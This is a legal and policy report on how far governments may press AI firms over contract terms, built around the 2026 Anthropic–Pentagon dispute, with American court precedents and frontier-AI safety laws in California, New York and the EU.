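# Limits of state authority over AI firms' product and contract terms

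## The question, and the ways a state can act on an AI firm

On 26 February 2026 Anthropic, the American maker of the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, use it for every lawful purpose. The company insisted on keeping its contractual bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request," its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). (The Pentagon has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) A day later President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to designate the company a risk to national security.

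The dispute is awkward for people who want governments to oversee AI more closely, because much of the case for oversight is that a private company should not have the last word on a dangerous technology. Hegseth made nearly the same point against Anthropic when he accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". If a state may tell a developer how to test a model before release, may it also tell the developer what to leave out of a sales contract? These may be two different powers, in which case the law needs a way to distinguish them, or they may be a single power, in which case giving the state a say over testing also gives it a say over contract terms.

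### Regulator, buyer, compeller, excluder, critic

A state can deal with a firm in at least five capacities. A bakery will do as the everyday example.

As lawmaker and regulator, the state makes rules for everyone in a line of business. A city, for example, can require all bakeries to keep their kitchens clean and label nuts, and its inspectors can fine those that don't, whether or not the city buys any bread. The AI equivalent is a law that requires developers to test their models, secure them against theft or report serious incidents.

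The state is also a customer. It can ask for the terms it wants and buy elsewhere if a firm refuses, in which case the firm loses only the order. Nobody in the Anthropic dispute denied the Pentagon this freedom. Amodei called the choice of contractors the department's prerogative, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), treated it as beyond dispute. But a very large customer can change what a whole industry sells. In January 2026 Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all the department's contracts for AI services. This clause, also called an "all lawful uses" term, lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the vendor's own rules are. A military buyer has a serious reason to want one. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the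 America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that took the government's side, Joel Thayer (2026) argued that a vendor who keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical product makes operations uncertain.

The state can sometimes compel a firm to fill an order. After a flood, for example, officials might order the bakery to supply the emergency shelter before its regular customers. The main American law of this kind is the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which the president can require firms to give priority to orders needed for national defence, and to supply information. Two days before the refusal, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. That would be a bigger step than requiring priority, because a power to have orders filled first does not obviously include a power to change the terms of sale.

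Exclusion goes further than buying elsewhere. Suppose the city decides that someone might tamper with the baker's bread, and puts the shop on a list of suppliers that no school, hospital or city caterer may buy from. The baker now loses customers who were happy with the bread. In federal procurement the equivalent is a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. The Pentagon used two statutes against Anthropic. Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) is the Pentagon's own, narrower power to keep suppliers out of national security systems. Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, contrasted the use of the 2018 law, which officials have rarely invoked, with the ordinary procurement channels the department could have used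 to wind down the relationship.

Finally, officials can pressure a firm without using any formal power. The mayor tells reporters that decent people buy their bread elsewhere, or lets the landlord know that the city would prefer another tenant. No rule has changed, so it is hard to say what the baker should appeal against. Trump applied some of this pressure in his announcement of 27 February, when he called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. But pressure can be hard to distinguish from a command. Hegseth declared in a post on X that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and the district court treated it as an order with legal effect.

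Within about a week, the US government used its position as a customer to press one company, threatened to compel it, moved to exclude it and denounced it in public. None of these actions set a rule for every developer, as regulation usually does.

American courts often use a coarser division between sovereign power, which the state exercises as ruler over everyone, and contractual power, which it exercises as a party to a contract. Judges give the state more discretion in the second role, because any employer or customer needs some freedom to choose whom it works with. Regulation and compelled supply are plainly sovereign, and declining to renew a contract is plainly contractual. Exclusion is harder to classify because it resembles a buyer's choice, but an official makes it for a great many buyers at once.

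### How the maker of a general-purpose model limits its use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so a model that qualified two years ago may not qualify now. Lawmakers often define the class by the amount of computation used in training, which is at least measurable. Claude is a large language model, a system that learns patterns from a huge body of text and uses them to write answers and, when it has tools, to carry out tasks.

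AI models cause trouble in contracts because they are general-purpose. The buyer and manufacturer of a torpedo do not need to discuss what it is for. But a model that can summarise intelligence reports can also sift through the location records of millions of people, and a maker that wants to allow the first use and prevent the second has to add safeguards. The district court described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude.

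Anthropic trains its model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, which includes refusing some requests. A refusal learned this way is part of the model, so it remains wherever the model is used. These refusals are imperfect because language models sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend.

Another is monitoring, which uses safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and in some cases block it. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Usage Policy* that a blocked user has not necessarily broken a rule, and it lets some users, such as those in cybersecurity, apply for adjusted safeguards.

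The remaining layer is the usage policy, which is a contract. Customers promise not to do certain things with the model, and Anthropic can warn them, slow their access or cut them off if it suspects that they have. The general version prohibits activities that matter to a defence ministry, including designing weapons, tracking people without their consent and using Claude for "battlefield management". Few armed forces could sign that version, so Anthropic negotiates. It reserves the right to tailor the restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authorities, and *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes exceptions it had written for selected agencies.

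A government customer soon notices if it is using the wrong version of a model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency and with its own partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

From March 2025 the Pentagon used a different product, a set of models for national security customers called Claude Gov, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. All three layers were weaker for this product. Anthropic had trained the models to be more accommodating and advertised in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) that they "refuse less" when handling classified information. Monitoring was limited to a tool that recorded a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic could not see the scores, and the tool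 could not intervene or affect the model's behaviour. By January 2026 the usage policy for Pentagon work permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The two disputed prohibitions were purely contractual. According to the district court, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. It also could not alter the model or shut it down once the model was running on the department's systems.

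Press coverage at the time differed from the court's account. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) described the restrictions as being both in the contract and in safeguards built into Claude, and Amodei wrote of "safeguards" that the Pentagon wanted removed. The court's account is the better one to rely on. Although it rests on a declaration from Anthropic's own head of public sector business, and it suited the company to say that it had no hidden switch, the government had good reason to contest the point and did not.

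Because the limit on surveillance was in the contract, the Pentagon needed only different wording. If the trained model itself had refused to help with surveillance, the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic's engineers to make a new one. A customer could also break a contractual limit without the vendor finding out. The government later argued in court that, whatever the contract said, Anthropic might quietly train its own moral and policy judgments into a future model before handing it over.

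### The legal ideas in play

Four ideas do most of the work when an American firm challenges the federal government.

An agency needs *statutory authority*, meaning a law that gives it the power to act. Section 3252, for example, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from certain sensitive systems, but the district court found nothing in it about keeping a company out of other agencies or stopping defence contractors from dealing with that company on unrelated work.

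An agency that has the authority to act can still lose in court if its decision was *arbitrary*. This test comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. A judge asks whether officials relied on factors Congress did not want them to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that doesn't fit their own evidence. The judge does not ask whether the decision was wise. The reasons officials give must also be their real ones. If a city closed a bakery over mice, but its records showed no evidence of mice and included an angry email from the mayor, the city would probably lose under a test like this. Judges still defer to agencies, especially on national security, where they are wary of second-guessing officials' predictions.

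*Due process* concerns how the government acts. Under the Fifth Amendment, it must normally give people notice and a chance to answer before it takes away their liberty or property. How much of a hearing it owes depends on what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how pressing the government's need is. A real emergency can justify acting before the hearing. An official's insult does not trigger the right by itself, but it can when combined with the loss of a legal right. In a 1971 case, the Supreme Court held that due process applied when officials publicly posted the names of "excessive" drinkers, because the law then barred anyone from selling them liquor. For a company, the comparable loss is losing the right to compete for government contracts on equal terms.

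The last idea is *protected speech*. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people or companies for what they say on public matters. Someone who brings a retaliation claim has to show that the speech was constitutionally protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech. This test is hard to apply in a contract dispute. Anthropic both refused a term and publicly explained why, but the government argued that the case involved no speech, only a vendor turning down a clause. If that is right, the First Amendment offers firms little protection in such disputes, and they must rely on the other three ideas.

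Courts have reached opposite results on two of these tools. In August 2026 the district court ruled for Anthropic on the exclusion under Section 3252. In September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion under Section 4713, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the litigation was continuing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

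### Development oversight and pressure over terms

This report distinguishes two kinds of state action toward AI firms. *Development oversight* means state rules on how firms build, test, secure, report on and release frontier models, such as a law that makes every developer test whether its models can help with biological weapons. *Pressure over terms* means state action meant to change what a firm sells, to whom, or under which contractual limits, such as the demand that Anthropic drop its two prohibitions.

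The labels describe what the state is trying to change, and they do not match the five capacities one to one. A government can pursue oversight as a buyer by refusing to purchase untested models. It can use the Defense Production Act to demand safety information or, as Hegseth threatened, to remove a restriction. A legislature could apply pressure over terms through ordinary regulation, with a statute forbidding AI firms to refuse military customers.

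Some actions would count as both oversight and pressure. Anthropic's two limits were in a contract, so the Pentagon could ask for their removal without affecting how anyone builds a model. If the next vendor had trained its model to refuse the same tasks, and the Pentagon asked for a version that complies, the demand would be about terms of sale, but meeting it would require changing the training. Whether oversight and pressure are different in kind, or the same power used for different ends, matters most in such cases.

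## Limits on state power over firms before the AI dispute, 1952 to 2025

The leading American case on whether a president can commandeer a company grew out of a disagreement about contract terms. Later disputes involved informal threats, cancelled contracts, conditions on public funding and orders to redesign a product. None of these cases closely matches the Anthropic dispute, but lawyers had to rely on them when it began.

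### The steel seizure

In late 1951 the American steel companies and their workers' union could not agree on new terms of employment. Neither federal mediators nor a wage board could settle the dispute, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. The United States was fighting in Korea, and almost every weapon its troops used contained steel. A few hours before the deadline, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. The order also empowered him to set the terms of employment.

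The companies obeyed under protest and sued. They won six to three at the Supreme Court in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). The government relied on the president's constitutional powers taken together, including his command of the armed forces, and did not claim that any statute authorised the seizure. Justice Hugo Black answered that a president's power must come from either an act of Congress or the Constitution. Taking private property to stop labour disputes from halting production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". Congress had considered emergency seizures of this kind in 1947 and rejected them. The Defense Production Act contained a seizure procedure, but the government called it too cumbersome and slow for the crisis.

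The 1952 ruling in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer restrains presidents more than it protects firms. Justice Black had no doubt that Congress could authorise taking private property for public use, or set wages and working conditions by law, so the case would have been little help to a steel company that objected to such a law.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but thought the line between presidential and congressional power less sharp than Black did, and lawyers now cite Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown* more than Black's opinion. Jackson sorted presidential actions into three groups by Congress's position on them. A president has the most power when he acts with Congress's express or implied authorisation, and anyone who challenges him then carries a heavy burden. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in "a zone of twilight", where the outcome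 is likely to depend on events more than on theory. If he acts against Congress's express or implied will, his power is "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold him only by holding that Congress has no power to act on the subject. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last group because Congress had already provided procedures for taking industrial property, including one for plants that failed to fill compulsory government orders, and Truman had used none of them.

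Jackson would allow a president the "widest latitude" in commanding the armed forces against the outside world, but not when the president turned that power inward on a lawful economic dispute. He noted that the Constitution makes Congress responsible for raising and supporting armies. If Congress chooses to rely on private enterprise for military supplies, he asked, can the executive respond to a lawful disagreement by seizing a plant and running it "upon Government-imposed terms"?

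That passage applies only imperfectly to an AI vendor that disagrees with the Pentagon, because Truman's lawyers admitted they had no statute, while an official who excludes a supplier usually cites one. Such an official claims to be acting with Congress's authorization, the strongest of Jackson's positions, and the dispute is then about how much the statute authorizes.

### Threats, lost contracts and public money

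*Youngstown* does not protect a firm when officials pressure it without issuing an order. The main protection in such cases has been the First Amendment, starting with *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a dispute about paperbacks.

A Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor notices listing publications it considered "objectionable" because they threatened the morals of the young. The commission could not ban books or fine anyone, but in the notices it mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, told the distributor that local police had the lists, and added that cooperation would make a referral unnecessary. A police officer then visited to check what the distributor had done, and the distributor took steps to stop the books circulating. When the publishers sued, the commission replied that it had only been advising booksellers of their legal rights. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*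 (1963), the Supreme Court sided with the publishers because the distributor had reasonably understood the notices as threats and so had not complied voluntarily.

Officials can therefore violate the First Amendment even if they have no formal power to punish. But the Court allowed officers to talk informally with people they suspect of breaking a valid law, if the aim is really to help them comply.

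Jobs and contracts raise a harder problem, since nobody has a right to either. Marvin Pickering, a high-school teacher in Illinois, wrote to a local newspaper criticising how his school board had handled earlier attempts to raise money. The board dismissed him, saying the letter was "detrimental to the efficient operation and administration of the schools". He won at the Supreme Court in *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). The Court rejected the theory that a government free to refuse someone a job may attach any condition to that job. It sought to balance the teacher's interest, as a citizen, in commenting on public matters against the state's interest, as an employer, in running an efficient service.

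Nearly thirty years later the Court extended that test to companies and the self-employed. The contractor in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) was a rubbish haulier in Wabaunsee County, Kansas, who persistently criticised the county commissioners. He complained about landfill charges, mismanagement and breaches of the state's open meetings law, and ran unsuccessfully for a seat on the board. In 1991 the commissioners voted two to one to end his contract.

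The commissioners argued that an independent contractor had no First Amendment protection against losing a contract. Umbehr wanted the Court to apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that its action was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The U.S. Justice Department sided with him, telling the Court that the Constitution prohibited the county from ending a contract in retaliation for speech and that the *Pickering* balance should not apply.

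The Court chose the balancing test by seven votes to two. A contractor must first prove that his speech on a matter of public concern motivated the termination, and showing that he spoke before the termination is not enough. If the government cannot prove that it would have ended the contract anyway, a judge weighs the speech against the government's legitimate interests as a customer, deferring to officials' reasonable view of those interests.

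The deference depends on whether the government uses sovereign or contractual power. The Court agreed that the county would have had to pass the strict test if it had used its sovereign power to punish Umbehr as a citizen, but gave it more latitude because it had acted as a customer. Umbehr had lost only that one customer, and he later signed new contracts with five of the six cities he had served. The Court therefore did not have to consider a county that also told the cities to drop him. It also left open whether a bidder with no existing contract could sue, so an AI firm rejected on its first bid for its public views could not rely on *Umbehr* alone.

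Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas. He thought legislatures had already dealt with favouritism in contracting, and in far more detail than judges could. The federal procurement rules alone ran to more than 5,000 pages and drew distinctions that "the blunt instrument of a constitutional prohibition" could not. He had a point, because a statute can specify which suppliers an agency may exclude, for what reasons and after what notice, while the balancing test gives a contractor little idea of whether it will win. But a statute written for ordinary procurement may not anticipate an official who wants to punish a contractor.

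The next case concerned conditions on government funding. In 2003 Congress authorised billions of dollars for private groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad. It attached two conditions, which the Supreme Court described in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc* (2013). Groups could not use the money to promote or advocate the legalisation or practice of prostitution, and they had to have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The plaintiffs objected to the required policy. They believed that public neutrality on prostitution helped their sensitive work in some parts of the world, as the Court recalled when the dispute returned in 2020.

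The groups won by six votes to two. The government may decide what its money pays for and may decline to fund some speech, but it may not make recipients profess a belief, because such a demand inevitably reaches beyond the work the money supports, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2013) summarized the ruling. This holds even if the government had no obligation to offer the money. When the case returned in 2020, the Court refused to extend the protection to the groups' legally separate foreign affiliates.

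An "all lawful uses" term looks more like the permitted kind of condition. It covers how the government uses the model it pays for, and the vendor can still offer stricter terms to everyone else. A clause requiring the vendor to drop its usage policy for all customers, or to declare publicly that the policy was wrong, would be much closer to the condition the Court struck down.

### Pressure through a firm's business partners

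The Supreme Court considered informal threats again in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), this time by officials who had targeted a speaker's insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun-rights group, offered its members insurance policies that outside companies administered and underwrote. Maria Vullo regulated all of those companies as head of New York's Department of Financial Services. In 2017 her department found that one of the policies, Carry Guard, illegally covered intentional criminal acts and that the NRA was promoting it without a licence. The NRA later conceded that the policies were unlawful.

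According to the NRA's complaint, Vullo then used the investigation to press insurers to stop working with gun groups. In February 2018, two weeks after a gunman murdered 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, she met executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market. She allegedly told them that she wanted to weaken the NRA, and that her department would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed. In April she wrote to insurers and financial firms, urging them to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. By the end of the year three companies had signed settlements with fines of $7 million, $1.3 million and $5 million. Under the first two, the insurers promised not to provide even lawful NRA-endorsed programmes, and the third imposed similar terms.

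The case reached the justices before any trial, so they had to assume that the allegations were true. They held unanimously that, on those allegations, the NRA had a First Amendment claim. A plaintiff must describe conduct that, in context, someone could reasonably understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. Courts consider the official's tone and authority, any mention of bad consequences, and how the recipient reacted. An offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them. The NRA had a claim even though the insurance was illegal and underwriting a policy is not speech. Vullo remained free to criticise the NRA as harshly as she liked and to enforce the insurance law against it.

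Of these cases, *Vullo* bears most obviously on an official who tells contractors to stop dealing with an AI company. It also shows how little a winning plaintiff may get. After the justices sent the case back, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ended the suit in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2025). It gave Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had already made clear that their conduct was unlawful. Every precedent the judges considered had involved pressure on a speaker or on someone who carried the speaker's words, such as a bookseller or billboard owner. The judges concluded that a reasonable official in 2017 and 2018 could not have known for certain that the same rule covered pressure on an insurer.

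The Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's second appeal on 23 February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. Hegseth gave Anthropic his deadline the next day. Officials who act now will find it harder to plead that the law was unclear, because of the 2024 ruling. Immunity also does not stop a court from ordering an agency to drop an unlawful policy, and such an order may help a company that is still losing customers more than damages would.

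### Apple and the order to rewrite a product

Those cases concern what officials may do to people who speak, whereas in the two Apple disputes a government wanted the company to change how its product worked.

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had an iPhone that one of them had used but could not get past the passcode, and ten wrong guesses might have erased the data. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the erase function, remove the delays between guesses and let agents enter guesses electronically. The order was based on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. The government's main precedent was a 1977 Supreme Court ruling that used the Act to make a telephone company help investigators record the numbers a suspect dialled.

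Apple replied that the telephone company had only lent existing equipment and staff, while Apple would have to create a tool it considered dangerous to all its customers. It estimated that the job would take six to ten people two to four weeks. It also argued that Congress had chosen not to impose such a duty, and that computer code is speech, so an order to write it was compelled speech. The government thought Apple was exaggerating a request about one phone, for which the government had a warrant and the owner's consent.

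In a separate drug case in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge refused to make Apple unlock a phone, partly because Congress had considered the subject without granting the power. That is close to Jackson's reasoning in the steel case. In March the FBI got into the San Bernardino phone with outside help and dropped its request. No appeals court decided the dispute, so it left no binding rule on whether a general statute can make a firm write software against its will, or on whether the First Amendment would prevent it.

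Britain had a more specific law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Under it, a minister can issue a notice requiring a communications company to maintain the technical ability to hand over data, once an independent judicial commissioner has approved the notice. The company may not reveal that it has received one. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Office, the British interior ministry, had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, including those of users outside Britain. Only the user held the keys to backups protected by Apple's strongest setting, Advanced Data Protection, so Apple could not read them and would have had to weaken the product to comply.

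Apple instead withdrew the setting from British customers and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April the tribunal rejected the government's request to keep the case's existence and the parties' names secret. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But by October newspapers were reporting a new order limited to British users' data. The year ended without a ruling on whether either order was lawful.

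A *Youngstown* argument would have done little for Apple in Britain, because Parliament had expressly granted the government the power. Apple's willingness to withdraw a feature and American diplomatic pressure limited the government, but neither is a legal right. British customers lost the feature's protection in the meantime.

### Google leaves Project Maven

Google's dispute over military work never reached a court. Google was a contractor on Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to identify objects in drone footage using AI. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to get out of "the business of war", and some resigned. That June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

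The Pentagon could legally find another supplier, and it did. Some officials were angry, and General Joseph Dunford, then the country's most senior military officer, publicly criticised Google for shunning the Pentagon while pursuing work in China. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from bidding for a military cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it wasn't sure the work would fit its principles. But no official designated Google a security risk or told other contractors to avoid it.

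The breach between Google and the Pentagon did not last. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google as one of four suppliers for a cloud programme worth up to $9 billion. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and that July it received a Pentagon AI agreement worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling as Anthropic's.

Maven shows how the Pentagon treated one vendor that left, and it supports the view that ordinary procurement can handle a refusal. It is weaker evidence about a vendor that wants to stay. Google let a fairly small contract expire. Anthropic wanted to keep supplying a model that the military was already using on classified systems, with two limits on its use, so the Pentagon had more to lose from a refusal and more reason to resent it.

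### What kind of thing a usage limit is

In the speech cases, the speech was separate from the work. What Umbehr wrote in the newspaper did not affect his trash hauling, and what the NRA said about guns would not have changed what Lloyd's insurance paid out. A vendor's limit on use is harder to classify, because the customer is objecting to the terms of the service itself. None of the precedents decides whether such a limit is speech, a product feature or just a contract term.

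The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, joined by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and others, made the case for speech protection in a brief supporting Anthropic. FIRE (2026) argued that people at Anthropic chose the values that shape Claude's answers, much as editors choose what a newspaper prints, and that the usage policy reinforces those choices. This argument is more persuasive about training than about the usage policy. A model that refuses a request produces or withholds words because of its makers' decisions. A clause banning mass surveillance reflects its author's values, but so does a landlord's ban on smoking. If reflecting values were enough, almost any term of sale would be protected speech.

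The 2016 Apple dispute, which ended without a ruling, is the nearest comparison for limits built into a product. For such a limit, including a refusal trained into a model, a court would have to decide whether a statute that lets the state obtain a product also lets it demand a different one. That question matters less for the disputed limits on Claude, which existed only in the contract.

If the limit is only a contract term, the First Amendment would protect the vendor's public statements about it but might not protect the vendor's refusal to delete it.

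## How oversight of frontier development took shape, 2023 to 2025

None of those older disputes involved rules written for AI developers, because hardly any existed before late 2023. Over the next two years, the US president, California, New York and the European Union each adopted rules on how firms test, secure and report on frontier models. Some critics feared that these rules would also give the state power over what AI firms sell and to whom.

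### Reports to Washington under the Defense Production Act

An American president needs legal authority to impose obligations on companies, as the steel case showed. When President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, he relied on the Defense Production Act for the part about frontier models.

The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the commerce secretary to require reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a large general-purpose model that could seriously endanger security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Until the secretary wrote a technical definition, the requirement covered models trained using more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also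 had to report the location and computing power of those clusters.

Developers had to report their training plans, their protections against theft, and who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Adding safeguards did not exempt a company, because the definition covered models even if their safeguards blocked the dangerous uses. But companies did not have to pass any test or get permission before releasing a model, and they still decided what to build, whom to sell it to and on what terms. The Commerce Department enforced the reporting clause, which contained no penalty or appeal of its own and left both to the Defense Production Act and general administrative law.

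President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The federal reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months.

### What California rejected and what it enacted

California's legislature had meanwhile tried to impose much stricter rules through *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, along with some expensively modified versions of them. Before training began, the developer would have had to secure the model, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million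 of damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes, or something comparably grave. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The state attorney general could have sued for up to 10 percent of the cost of the computation used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. Those penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or imminently threatened public safety. A judge could also have awarded damages or ordered the developer to stop. Because the attorney general would have had to go to court, a developer could have contested the case before paying anything. Developers could still have chosen their own tests and safeguards, but they would not have been free to release any model they wanted.

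Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, after opposition from much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to regulating models by their size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. But he still thought there was a problem to solve, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted."

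He had a point about size, since computation is only a rough proxy for danger. But a developer can estimate how much computation a model will use before training starts, while his alternative depends on abilities that nobody can test until the model exists.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53. The bill drew on a report by a California expert group and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Despite the veto message, it kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

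AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an archive of AI laws, sets out the duties of large developers. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it decides whether a model is dangerously capable, what it does if so, how it secures the weights and how it uses outside assessors. The framework addresses "catastrophic" risks, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

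The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model. Every three months, it normally sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger. Smaller developers above the computation threshold must publish a simpler transparency report and file the same incident reports.

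Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, by suing for up to $1 million per violation, and the company can again defend itself in court before any penalty is imposed. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models. The developer decides how much risk to accept, but the state can penalise it for breaking the framework it has published.

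### New York's register and Europe's lower threshold

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with California's law, and she and legislators then compromised, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. She signed the act in December 2025 and the agreed amendments in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

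The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's triggers and most of its duties, with some differences. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each risk. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the attorney general must sue to collect it.

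New York also created a register. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement naming its main owners, and must pay a share of the regulator's costs. The requirement somewhat resembles a licence, except that the act gives the regulator no grounds for refusing a company that files a complete and truthful statement and pays. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. The regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can make further rules, including additional reporting requirements. Otherwise New York leaves a developer about as much freedom as California does.

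The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, is presumed to have "systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below that threshold and can change the threshold itself. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training at that level cost tens of millions of euros.

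The makers of such models must test them (including by adversarial testing), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act does not specify how. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, outlines steps a company can take. Under the provision quoted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that does not follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. A company can therefore choose its method, but the Commission judges whether that method is adequate.

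Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to share its preliminary findings first and give the company a chance to respond. The company can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

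Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems that suppliers sell, or customers use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that also sells its public model to an army must still follow the Act's rules for that model.

### One developer under three laws

Suppose a US company earned $2 billion last year, has just trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and wants to offer it in California, New York and the EU. The model's training compute is three times the American threshold and thirty times the European one, and the company's revenue is four times the level that makes it "large". *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) points out that the AI Act applies to US companies that want to operate in the EU market.

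| | California, in force | New York, from 1 January 2027 | European Union, in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Publish a safety framework | Publish a safety framework; file a disclosure statement and pay the assessed share | Notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations, or of knowing that it will; test the model and reduce systemic risks |
| At release | Publish a transparency report with summaries of risk assessments | The same | Have technical documentation ready; publish a summary of the training data |
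| Regularly | Send a summary of internal risks, normally every three months; review the framework yearly | The same; renew the disclosure statement every two years | Keep assessing and reducing risks |
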